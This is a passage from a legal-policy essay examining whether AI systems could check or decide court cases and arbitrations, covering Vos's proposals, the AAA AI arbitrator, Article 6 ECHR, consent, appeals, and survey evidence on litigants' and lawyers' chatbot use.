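An error-free sample from last year's model is weak evidence that this year's model is accurate. If the provider updates the model every three months, the court needs a new sample of 300 after each update. The law and the cases can also change, even if the software doesn't. If Parliament amends a housing statute, a tool that was right about the old rule in all 300 sampled cases could be wrong about the new rule in every case.

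### The litigant whose case is wrong

The most serious objection to relying on samples is that a litigant is owed a correct decision in her own case. A tenant who has wrongly lost her home will take little comfort from knowing that 99 per cent of the other decisions were right. Manufacturers can accept a small number of faulty products, but a court is supposed to do justice to each person who comes before it.

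Human judges also make mistakes, so no court can guarantee a correct decision. If a judge working alone is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and the tool in 1 per cent, using the judge instead of the tool would produce 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. The objection to checking only the system is therefore more convincing as a demand for answerability, which such checks don't provide, than as a demand for guaranteed correctness.

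Defenders of system-level checking can reply that appeals and complaints catch errors the sample misses. A litigant who thinks a decision is wrong asks for a human to review it, so judges spend their time only on disputed cases. This reply works fairly well for Garfield, because a debtor who receives a letter demanding too much can dispute the claim and have a court decide it. But a debtor who ignores the claim form can lose by default, without a judge considering whether he owes the money.

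The reply is weaker for judgments. Green points out that a right to human review after the event burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the money or knowledge to use it. Those who can use it may still wait a long time. Schwemer and Koivisto raised a similar doubt on Verfassungsblog, that human review of online platforms' automated decisions may come too late to prevent harm. If 100 tenants in 10,000 wrongly lose and 20 of them appeal successfully, the other 80 still have no remedy.

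A court could make review much easier to get by offering every losing party a free rehearing before a judge who hasn't seen the machine's draft and so isn't influenced by it. If a tenth of 10,000 litigants asked for one and each rehearing took four hours, the judges would need 4,000 hours instead of the 40,000 needed to decide every case themselves. The tenants would need to stay in their homes while they waited. If nearly everyone who lost asked for a rehearing, most of the saving would disappear.

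Even free rehearings help only people who suspect a mistake. A tenant who reads a fluent and confident judgment may assume that the law is against her. Checking a sample of decisions can also help people who don't appeal, because a tool often makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a checker finds that it has treated a council's discretion as a duty, for example, the court can search the tool's other decisions for the same error and contact the people affected. But the court would need the power to reopen judgments that nobody had appealed, and courts are usually reluctant to do that because the winning side has relied on them.

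## Whether machines may decide cases if the parties consent

A litigant could agree in advance to let a machine decide her case and accept the risk that it gets the answer wrong. Nobody would then have to pretend that a judge had checked the decision. Vos would allow this for some disputes if both sides freely consent, but he expects human judges to keep the final say on people's basic legal rights. Others think some decisions should stay with human judges even if machines make fewer mistakes.

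### A damages claim decided in minutes

Vos's main example is a personal injury claim in which the parties disagree only about the amount. In 2025 Vos suggested that a claimant might prefer a machine's figure now to a similar, perhaps identical, figure from a judge in two years, especially if she could still appeal to a judge. In Sydney, Vos gave another example, the valuation of shares in disputes brought by minority shareholders.

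Vos found support in a report by Le Club des Juristes, *Intelligence artificielle et justice civile*. According to him, the report treats assessing damages as largely mechanical once a machine has access to every relevant recent decision. But the recommendation he quotes is only to consider using algorithmic systems, which could mean a tool that suggests a figure to a judge. It does not call for the machine's figure to be binding.

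Assessing damages also takes more judgment than it appears to. Suppose an injured woman loses £10,000 a year in wages, and the parties disagree about whether she will be off work for two years or ten. Her lost earnings are roughly £20,000 or £100,000, and no number of earlier awards will show which is right. Somebody has to assess the medical evidence and decide whether to believe her.

Vos attaches conditions to his proposal. In Edinburgh he said that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after Parliament or its equivalent has carefully debated the change and amended the law. In Sydney he left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. He also accepted that most countries have not yet built the specialised models this would need or tested them for reliability and bias. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*,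 Vos (2026) predicted that machines would inform or direct routine decisions in 15 or 20 years' time.

Vos cited eBay as evidence that people already accept machine-made decisions. He said it decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them without human intervention. But a buyer who loses a dispute over a £15 phone case loses only £15 and can still complain elsewhere. Her acceptance of that result is weak evidence that she would accept a machine deciding her compensation for a back injury.

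### Whether it matters who decides

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, has long argued that people want the outcomes professionals produce, rather than the professionals themselves. In *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), he applied this argument to courts, where people in a dispute want a fair, affordable and timely result. On this view, if a machine can provide that result, the absence of a judge is not in itself a loss.

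Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, turned a similar idea into a test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argued that if expert readers find an AI's written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, we should be willing to accept it as a judge, however it works internally. He chose persuasion because hard cases often have no agreed answer to compare with the AI's.

Language models have made this test much easier to pass and less informative, since the experiments Vos mentioned at Durham suggest that the models can argue either side equally well. The test would be better if the experts read the evidence and reached their own view before seeing the machine's opinion. That would take hours per case, but an oversight body could do it for a sample of cases.

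The loser of a case needs some reason to accept the result, even if the winner may not care who decided it. Susskind's side can fairly reply that people who value a human judge can refuse to consent, but this assumes that refusing is a real option.

### Experiments with models and judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested whether a language model decides cases as judges do. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The materials came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with a precedent.

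Legally, only the precedent should have mattered. It strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the human judges. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into behaving more like the judges but failed. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules without regard to sympathy or consequences.

Their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated with GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

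These results are good evidence that a model can apply a stated rule more consistently than judges do, but much weaker evidence that it should decide cases. The precedent in the war crimes appeal was weak, so a good judge might have declined to follow it. Both cases were fictional, with written materials and no witnesses to assess. The judges also knew that nobody's liberty or money depended on their answers.

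The small number of cases further limits what the experiments can show. Running a model hundreds of times on one problem shows how reliably it answers that problem, but not how it would do on hundreds of different ones. A perfect score on a single car accident case therefore can't support an estimated error rate the way an error-free sample of 300 different letters could. The experiments also didn't measure how long a judge would need to check the model's answer.

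### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. Because it already depends on consent, it is the obvious place to try Vos's proposal. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch of an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone.

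The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page about the service, describe the process:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and a human arbitrator's pay. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and any existing agreement to arbitrate with the association leads to ordinary arbitration.
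2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's national list.
4. The AI prepares summaries and analyses of the key issues. The arbitrator can edit the summaries and give the AI feedback on the analyses.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs.
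6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

After that, the arbitrator can correct clerical and calculation errors, but can't reconsider who should have won.

The rules set no limit on the value of a claim, although Vos thought there was one and was unsure whether it was $25,000 or $50,000. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* says the service is open only to low-value cases without live witnesses or complex issues, and that there are plans to extend it to larger claims and other industries. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) also expects it to cover more kinds of dispute later this year.

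The documents differ on whether the AI decides anything. According to the association's web page, only the human arbitrator decides. Under the rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews. An earlier version of the rules made the human responsible for "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed", which makes it clearer that the arbitrator may disagree with the AI.

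The association claims that the service cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and resolves disputes 20 to 25 per cent faster. These figures need some caution. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". On its current page, the association calls them early results but does not state how many cases they come from, how often arbitrators change the AI's draft, or how often they change who wins.

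Use of the AAA's AI arbitrator may still be low. In *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, Simson (March 2026) reported that many lawyers liked the idea but were reluctant to be the first to try it.

### Whether the arbitrator has time to disagree

The human arbitrator faces a milder form of the problem that Vos described for judges. The rules don't state how much of the $2,500 she receives. If she gets $1,500 and normally charges $300 an hour, the payment covers five hours of work. If she needs three hours to read the file and four to test the AI's legal analysis, she would have to accept a lower hourly rate or skip part of the check.

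She would also lose little by skipping it. The rules protect her and the association from liability for anything they do or fail to do in the case, and the parties can't call her as a witness to explain her award. Her reputation could still suffer, but a losing party who sees only the final award can't tell how much of it she wrote.

Omer Er, a New York lawyer, raised this worry in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report). He pointed out that the arbitrator now assesses a machine's reasoning instead of deciding afresh, and he wanted her to actively edit that reasoning rather than just endorse it. He added that a losing party might challenge an award by arguing that the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision.

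Pipkin, a construction arbitrator who helped test the system in 2025, was more confident in *From Skeptic to Steward*. He was persuaded partly because human arbitrators would review and sign each award. But the association published his account and lists him among the arbitrators for the service, and he gave no data on how well the review works.

The process does address the difficulty of checking in one good way, by having the parties examine the AI's summaries themselves. They know the facts and have opposite interests, so if the AI overlooks an invoice that helps the builder, the builder will probably notice. This makes the arbitrator's job easier without relying on anyone's goodwill.

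But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They can correct its account of the evidence but can't point out that it has misread a case. Showing them the draft before the arbitrator signs it would fix this, because the losing side would search it for mistakes. It would also invite that side to reargue the whole case, so the association would have to accept a slower process.

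Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties shouldn't agree to a process like this. But he warned that a court might refuse to enforce an award on public policy grounds, which the New York Convention on arbitral awards allows. This safeguard is much narrower than the appeal to a human judge that he had in mind for damages claims.

### An independent and impartial tribunal

Courts are harder to change than arbitration because they exercise the power of the state, including over people who never agreed to it. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a fair, public and reasonably prompt hearing when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge. The hearing must be before an "independent and impartial tribunal" established by law. Vos thinks an AI probably can't be such a tribunal, although he sees arguments on both sides.

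His first reason is that a machine's training and programming determine its answers, so it can only mimic independence. He concedes that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but he argued at Durham that machines differ because they have no emotions and can't show mercy or sympathy.

This reading of "independent and impartial" is weak. Sympathy for one side may make a judge less impartial, as the war crimes experiment suggests. Mercy also has little relevance to a dispute over the value of a shareholding.

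A better argument is that a machine may not be independent of whoever controls it. The European Court of Human Rights judges a tribunal's independence by how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the tribunal appears independent. A government can't easily dismiss a judge for awarding too much against it. But if a ministry buys the model, pays for its updates and can change its instructions overnight, it could reduce awards against itself in thousands of cases without anyone noticing. Giving control to an independent body would weaken this argument, but the tribunal would still depend on the company that built the model.

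Vos also suggested that if a machine can't be a tribunal, Article 6 may be breached whenever machine learning informs a judicial decision. That seems too strong, because judges have always used research by assistants, who aren't tribunals either. The problem arises when the judge merely signs a decision that the machine has made.

Most European institutions have taken the stricter view that a human must decide cases. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, 2025) collects their statements. In 2020, for example, the Council of the EU concluded that a human must always make a court's decision and can't delegate it to an AI tool. The European Commission argued the same year that only a judge can guarantee genuine respect for fundamental rights and take account of changes in society. These statements aren't binding, and neither is the AI Act's statement on human decisions,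 because it is in a recital.

Strikaitė-Latušinskaja concludes that the European approach firmly excludes autonomous AI judges, though she accepts that better systems may force Europe to reconsider where the boundary lies. This seems right as a description of policy, but requiring a human to make every decision doesn't explain why a claimant who would prefer a machine shouldn't be able to choose one.

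Article 6 also provides an argument for allowing machines to decide cases, because it requires a hearing "within a reasonable time". A court that keeps people waiting for years may breach this requirement even if its human judges are independent. A government that rejects machines because the same sentence requires an independent tribunal must still find enough human judges to hear cases on time.

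### Reasons that belong to somebody

The European Court of Human Rights also treats giving reasons for a decision as part of a fair trial. A court must deal with the arguments that could decide the case, though it needn't answer every point. Reasons show the parties that the judge heard them and help the loser decide whether to appeal.

A machine could quite easily meet this duty to give reasons. At the European level the duty is mainly formal and requires adequate reasons, not necessarily correct ones. A language model can answer every argument the parties raised, in plain language, within a minute, which is more than many overworked judges do. The duty would prevent machine-made judgments only if it required the reasons to be those of the person who decided.

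A practical argument supports that stricter meaning. Judges sometimes change the result they intended because they find, while drafting, that they can't justify it. Writing reasons is therefore a check on the decision. A model that can justify either result never meets this obstacle, so writing reasons is a weaker check on its decisions.

Human judges don't always give their real reasons either. Spamann and Klöhn found that judges treated sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants very differently, but the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendants' characters. A losing defendant who read those reasons would not have learned what made the difference. This weakens the claim that human judges always explain their decisions, but a litigant can at least ask an appeal court to hold the judge to the reasons she gave.

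### New law from old cases

Many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer, and judges change the law gradually by choosing between them. Vos fears that the law would stop developing if machines made all the decisions. He said at Exeter that human judges would remain crucial because society changes and machines probably can't adapt legal principles for people's benefit as judges can.

The association trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the National Law Review. Er worries that such training could entrench past biases and suppress arguments that didn't appear in those awards. A builder with a new argument might then do better before a human, but she could find this out only after the AI arbitrator had ruled against her.

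The same difficulty arises with damages, where it also threatens accuracy. The machine Vos describes depends on recent decisions by judges. If nearly every claimant chose the machine, judges would make few new awards, and the machine would increasingly copy its own earlier figures. Its awards might then not reflect changes in the cost of care or in how society regards a psychiatric injury. Courts could prevent this by continuing to send a share of ordinary claims to judges, which would also keep judges in practice.

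This is a reason to have humans decide some cases, but not any particular litigant's case. Few claims about a broken wrist, for example, change the law. A legal system could let machines decide routine claims and leave cases that raise a new legal point to judges, as long as someone could recognise which cases those were.

### Huq and the right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq concluded that people should not have a general right to a human decision. He found that none of four possible justifications supports such a right: that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual, and that machines harm people outside the case.

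His alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A person would be entitled to a properly designed machine and could go to court to challenge one that was inaccurate or discriminatory. In many cases this might protect her better than a tired official would. But the protection depends on access to good tests, and she would need expert help to show that a machine was badly calibrated.

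Huq was writing mainly about government tools that make predictions, for instance about bail or welfare, before language models could draft judgments. His criticism still applies to the broad claim that a human decision is always better, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that a human decision is better in particular cases. When a court decides whether to withdraw treatment from a dying patient, it isn't making a prediction that later events will prove right or wrong. Vos suggested that what matters in such cases may be whether society can accept and empathise with the outcome. If so, greater accuracy is little reason to prefer a machine, because there may be nothing to measure that accuracy against.

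Defenders of human judgment also argue that only a person appointed by the state can exercise its power to take away someone's child or liberty. A parliament could pass a law appointing a machine, but the family would still have nobody to hold responsible. Consent doesn't seem to solve the problem for these decisions either. The child usually hasn't agreed to anything, and a defendant jailed before trial would have a strong reason to accept any procedure that got him out sooner.

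### Consent and the two-year wait

Commercial parties who choose an AI arbitrator can usually refuse it without hardship, but an injured claimant who can't work may agree to one only because they can't wait two years for a judge.

Suppose a judge would award a claimant £20,000 in two years' time, and she is borrowing at 20 per cent a year until then. Ignoring any interest or early payment that the court might order, the award is worth about £13,900 to her today. She would be better off accepting £14,000 from a machine now, even though it had undervalued her claim by 30 per cent. The insurer would be happy to consent too. Their consent would show only that the machine's decision was better for them than waiting for a judge, which is a low standard when the wait is long.

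In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that a speed skater had not freely accepted arbitration, because she couldn't compete professionally without agreeing to it. The arbitrators therefore had to meet the standards of Article 6. The injured claimant has more choice than the skater did, because she can wait for a judge. But she has less choice the longer the wait is and the poorer she is.

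How easily claimants can refuse the machine also depends on what governments do with the time it saves. Suppose a court's judges can decide 1,000 claims a year, and the court receives 1,000 new claims a year and has a backlog of 2,000. A new claimant waits two years. If 400 of the new claimants choose the machine each year, the judges can clear the backlog in five years, and the shorter wait makes the machine easier to refuse. If the government instead cuts the number of judges so that they can decide only 600 claims a year, the backlog stays at 2,000 and the wait rises to three years and four months. The claimants who accepted the machine have then helped to make it harder for later claimants to refuse it.

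Consent is also supposed to be informed, and one side is likely to know much more. An insurer with thousands of claims will soon learn which injuries the machine undervalues, and can agree to use it only for those. The claimant will probably use it once. Dechert describes a "Resolution Simulator" that the association plans for its own system, which would let one party try out its documents and see a modelled decision. That could help a claimant, but a company that has run it 500 times will learn more than she will.

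A rule could reduce this advantage by requiring each insurer to accept or refuse the machine for a whole class of claims before seeing any of them. It could also let the claimant change her mind within a few weeks of the decision. She would then be consenting to an actual figure, which is easier to understand than a description of a model. The insurer would lose some certainty and might want the same right.

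Vos's argument relies on informed consent, so it fails if agreement becomes as automatic as he expects. People can sensibly stop investigating a service that has earned their trust, as most of us do with lifts. But their consent is then no longer a check on the machine, so somebody else must check it.

Requiring both sides to agree also limits how many cases machines can decide. A tenant facing eviction usually gains from delay, so she would have little reason to consent, however accurate the machine was. The same is true of many debtors. A court under financial pressure might respond by charging a higher fee for a human judge, and the people who most need the choice would then no longer be making it freely.

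### Appeals that nobody brings

Allowing an appeal to a human judge makes Vos's proposal much more attractive, because the judge could correct the machine's mistakes. But this works only if somebody appeals and the judge examines the case properly.

English appeal courts don't normally rehear a case. As Vos explained at Durham, they don't allow an appeal merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. If judges deferred to a machine in the same way, many of its factual mistakes would go uncorrected. Under Vos's proposal, therefore, at least the first human review would need to be a fresh hearing. Even that might not satisfy Article 6 where a party hasn't consented. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights held that an ordinary criminal court had to be impartial itself, even though the defendant could appeal.

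The number of appeals is a poor measure of the quality of decisions. Vos often gives the example of the irritable judge of the past, whose erratic decisions probably led to no more appeals than those of calmer judges today, to show that people accept unjust results surprisingly easily. A court therefore couldn't conclude from a low appeal rate that its machine was working well.

Small, consistent errors are the hardest for appeals to catch. Suppose a machine sets damages £1,000 too low in 10,000 claims, and an appeal costs £3,000. No claimant has a financial reason to appeal, though together they have lost £10 million. If the machine set damages £1,000 too high instead, an insurer responsible for 2,000 of the claims would lose £2 million and would gladly pay for an appeal to correct the method. Appeals would tend to correct the errors that hurt insurers and leave the ones that hurt claimants.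 If the machine also learned from appeal decisions, its awards could drift downwards.

Trade unions or groups of claimants could fund test cases, but they would first have to discover that the awards were too low. The claims that courts kept for judges would help reveal this. If judges valued 500 randomly chosen claims without seeing the machine's figures, the court could compare the two figures for each claim and should be able to detect a consistent gap of £1,000. At four hours per claim, this would take 2,000 hours, about a working year for one judge. The parties have no reason to pay for that, so the court would have to.

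## Whether clients turn to AI first and lawyers have to follow

Machine-made judgments are probably years away, but Vos thinks people with legal problems already turn to AI first. In his Sydney lecture he said "every litigant" asks a chatbot before contemplating a lawyer, though he later softened this to "almost every". Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* reports that Vos had told an Old Bailey audience in February that almost every litigant in person and small business now uses AI. He said the "first port of call" used to be a lawyer and is now ChatGPT or Copilot.

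### How many people ask a chatbot

A large British survey suggests a much lower figure. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, questioned 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. JUSTICE's report on the survey, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, found that 233 (16.3 per cent) of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years had used a chatbot for help with it. The figure among 18- to 24-year-olds was 26 per cent.

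This is an imperfect test of Vos's claim. Some of the disputes date from early 2024, when fewer people used chatbots, so the figure for a dispute that starts today is probably higher. People who go to court may also use chatbots more than people who are arguing with a shop about a refund. But the participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and are probably more comfortable with technology than average, which could make the figure too high. The error would have to be very large for the true share to be almost everyone rather than one in six.

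Chatbots don't seem to have replaced other help either. Only 6 per cent of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9 per cent, against 44.6 per cent of non-users). Chatbots may be taking work from solicitors, but chatbot users were also younger and may have had different kinds of dispute.

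Even among people who didn't use a chatbot, more than half never went to a solicitor. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the legal regulators in England and Wales, estimates that about 32 per cent of adults with a legal problem get no professional support. Vos limited his remark about the past to people who could find and afford a lawyer, which leaves out many people.

Only about half of U.S. adults use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). But Hollenbeck (2026), in *Survey*, an article for the transcription company Rev, reported that 65 per cent of Americans had asked a chatbot for legal help. These figures can't both be right, and I would trust Pew's because Pew has nothing to sell to law firms.

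Small businesses may come closer to Vos's description. LegalZoom's *AI and Entrepreneurship in 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,000 current and aspiring American business owners and found that nearly half regularly used AI tools. Asked how completely AI replaced a professional service, 19 per cent said fully and another 31 per cent said it did most of the work. The question covered professional services in general, and LegalZoom sells legal services to the kind of people it surveyed.

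None of these surveys covers the EU. Prince cites OECD figures, which include many EU countries, showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. The figures don't show how many of those firms ask AI about the law, or whether they ask it before they ask a lawyer.

So Vos described a growing minority as if it were nearly everyone. He may be right in a few years. Pew's figure has risen from a third in 2024, although Pew worded the question differently then.

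### What people do with the answer

The number of clients who consult chatbots would matter less if they carefully checked the answers. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, looked for evidence of checking in posts on Reddit, a discussion site. They searched three forums about law and three about AI tools for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out posts that seemed to describe using AI for a real legal matter, and two of the researchers then kept only first-hand accounts. Of the remaining 153 posts, 90 per cent mentioned ChatGPT and 77 per cent described using AI to draft a letter or another document.

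About 17 per cent of the posts reported an independent check with an authoritative source, a professional or another AI model. More than half of these compared several models, which is a weak check because two models can easily make the same mistake. About 20 per cent of the posters asked other Reddit users for their views while there was still time to act on them. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 63 and 80 per cent of the posts mentioned neither kind of check.

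A poster who looked up the statute may not have thought it worth mentioning, so the study's count of people who checked is a minimum. Posters may not be typical either. Among posts that described a clear result, good results outnumbered bad ones by roughly 20 to 1, which probably reflects what people like to post. In the JUSTICE survey, nearly all chatbot users consulted other sources too. Reading a government website or asking a friend isn't necessarily a check on the chatbot's answer, but the survey makes me doubt that four in five people simply do what the chatbot tells them.

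People who asked Reddit got help of uneven quality. Two-thirds of the comments in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11 per cent in the technology forums. But posts in the legal forums averaged only 2.5 comments, while those in the technology forums averaged 38.4.

People who don't check an answer have little to go on except its text. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested how persuasive that text is in three experiments with 288 people in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered all of them, and three British lawyers each answered the ones in their own field. In the first two experiments, participants saw nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

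| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote the advice? | Average for ChatGPT | Average for lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In the third experiment, another 110 people tried to tell which answers came from ChatGPT. Given one answer from ChatGPT and one that wasn't, they would have identified ChatGPT's about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

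Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice only when they weren't told who wrote it. The small difference in the second row, where they were told, could easily be chance. That row is the closest to real life, because a client who opens ChatGPT knows the advice comes from an AI. It suggests that people trust a chatbot about as much as a lawyer.

The study didn't assess whether the advice was right, so it doesn't show whether they should. One person asked about a ticket their father had received under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking the traffic orders for a particular road. A reader without legal training would have had no reason to prefer the lawyer's answer.

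The second experiment repeated the result of the first with new participants, but the same team ran it with the same 18 pairs of answers. It doesn't show that people would prefer ChatGPT to other lawyers, or that they would react the same way to newer models. The lawyers' answers were also longer and in simpler language, so participants may have liked ChatGPT's brevity or mistaken its difficult prose for expertise. Owens and colleagues cite the experiment but did not try to repeat it.

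### More people in court without a lawyer

The best caseload figures come from the American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which a party had no lawyer had long averaged 11 per cent, but reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found almost the same increase among plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent, in about 2.8 million filings. Both studies count cases in the same courts, so their agreement confirms the rise but does not show that chatbots caused it.

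The pattern of the rise does point towards chatbots. Shah and Levy found the increase in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, which a chatbot can draft easily, and not in more complex ones. They also ran 1,600 court documents through software that detects AI-written text, and the share it flagged rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*.

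But 18 per cent may be too low to explain the whole increase. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed the same, a rise from 11 to 16.8 per cent means that nearly two in five self-represented cases are additional ones. The 18 per cent leaves out litigants who planned a case with a chatbot but wrote it up themselves, as well as AI-written text that the software missed. Something else may also have encouraged people to sue. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reported on it.

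The extra litigants don't seem to be winning much. Levy told MLex that people without lawyers still very rarely won (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that 61.1 per cent of complaints flagged as AI-written ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others, and that the flagged ones were no more likely to win. These figures don't show that AI made the complaints worse, because people may be using chatbots to bring weak cases that no lawyer would take and that they would previously have dropped.

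Judges' impressions are more favourable. Vos reported that his colleagues find many AI-drafted arguments from litigants in person better than what such litigants used to write, and The Executive Brief quotes an American judge, Braswell, who has also seen better drafting. Better drafting is compatible with more dismissals, because a bad claim is easier to recognise when it is clearly written. Vos also said that people were clearly bringing more cases, but he gave no figures for England and Wales. For employment claims, he relied on a newspaper report that AI was encouraging people to include every argument they could think of.

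### Lawyers are ahead of their clients

Vos expects lawyers to have to follow their clients in adopting AI, but surveys suggest that lawyers moved first. State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 30 to 62 per cent in two years, and that they used it most often for legal research. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a software company, in which 69 per cent used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The Law Gazette reported a higher figure, 89 per cent, from a survey in the UK and Ireland by Clio, which also sells software to law firms.

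These numbers depend heavily on the question asked. Clio counted lawyers who use AI "in some capacity", which could include tidying up an email. Thomson Reuters, which also sells AI tools to lawyers, put the use of generative AI at only 26 per cent in 2025, as Prince notes. Using AI at work also covers more than using a chatbot for help with one dispute. Still, the gap between these figures and the 16.3 per cent in the JUSTICE survey is wide enough to cast doubt on Vos's order of events.

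Large firms have adopted AI too. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* lists Freshfields and Quinn Emanuel as customers for Anthropic's legal product, and Freshfields and Weil among the firms trying Google's. Attitudes seem to have changed quickly. One of the two legal experts interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) called even using ChatGPT for legal work "a little shameful".

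The 8am survey also found that firms lag well behind their individual lawyers in adopting AI. This makes checking harder, because a managing partner can't easily supervise the use of tools that the firm hasn't adopted. The gap also suggests that many lawyers took up AI to save time, without a client or employer requiring it.

There is less evidence about what clients want in return. Vos spoke of clients who pay a fraction of the old fee to have AI advice confirmed, but that doesn't show how many corporate clients demand lower fees or how many insist on human review. Many clients may not know there is anything to negotiate. In Clio's survey, only 7 per cent recalled their lawyer telling them AI was involved.

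Members of the public do say they want a human involved. Keating and Gosling (2026), in *AI in Legal Services*, held workshops and surveyed 1,000 adults for the Legal Services Board. People considered some human oversight one of five non-negotiable protections. But 64 per cent also expected AI to make legal services more affordable, and Keating and Gosling warn that the two expectations conflict. People didn't have to pay for the oversight they asked for in the survey, so their answers don't show how much of it they would buy.

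### The work that clients bring

Keating and Gosling interviewed experts who described clients coming to lawyers with AI-generated documents and ideas about the law. The experts expected this to encourage "unbundling", in which the client does part of the work and the lawyer does the rest. Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services* reports that in a 2025 survey of 3,750 people who had used legal services, a record 21 per cent had divided the work this way. The increase was only three percentage points, and some or all of it may be unrelated to AI.

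Suppose the company with the lease had asked a chatbot first, and its director now brings the solicitor an advice citing twenty authorities. He wants her to confirm it for £200, but reading all the authorities would take five hours and cost £1,000. She could skim the advice and approve it, which is what Vos fears. Or she could spend an hour on the four most important authorities and state in writing that she hasn't checked the rest. She would then be answerable only for the checking she had done, although the director may tell his colleagues that she approved the whole advice.

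A client who brings in an AI draft pays the lawyer specifically to check it. Ordinarily the firm produces the draft, and checking is a hidden cost it can cut without anyone noticing. So clients who turn to AI first may create a market for checking, even if they won't pay for a complete check.

Clients are also starting to check their lawyers' work. Some participants in the JUSTICE study asked a chatbot whether their solicitor's work was good enough, and one was unimpressed to learn that a conveyancing solicitor had verified the height of a building on Google Maps. A solicitor who signs an advice without reading it now runs the risk that her client will put it through another model and ask her about a case that doesn't seem to exist. That gives her a reason to check more carefully, but it also gives her more work, because she has to answer the chatbot's bad objections as well as its good ones.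 If ten clients each send her three objections and each takes 20 minutes to answer, she loses ten hours, and few clients will expect to pay for them.

The pressure on lawyers to use AI is hardest to avoid when the other side sends an AI-written document. A claimant without a lawyer can use AI to produce a 30-page claim in an afternoon, and the defendant's solicitor has to read it whether or not she uses AI. Her client pays for every hour she spends reading it, so he has a good reason to ask her to use an AI summary instead.

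## What checking costs compared with doing the work

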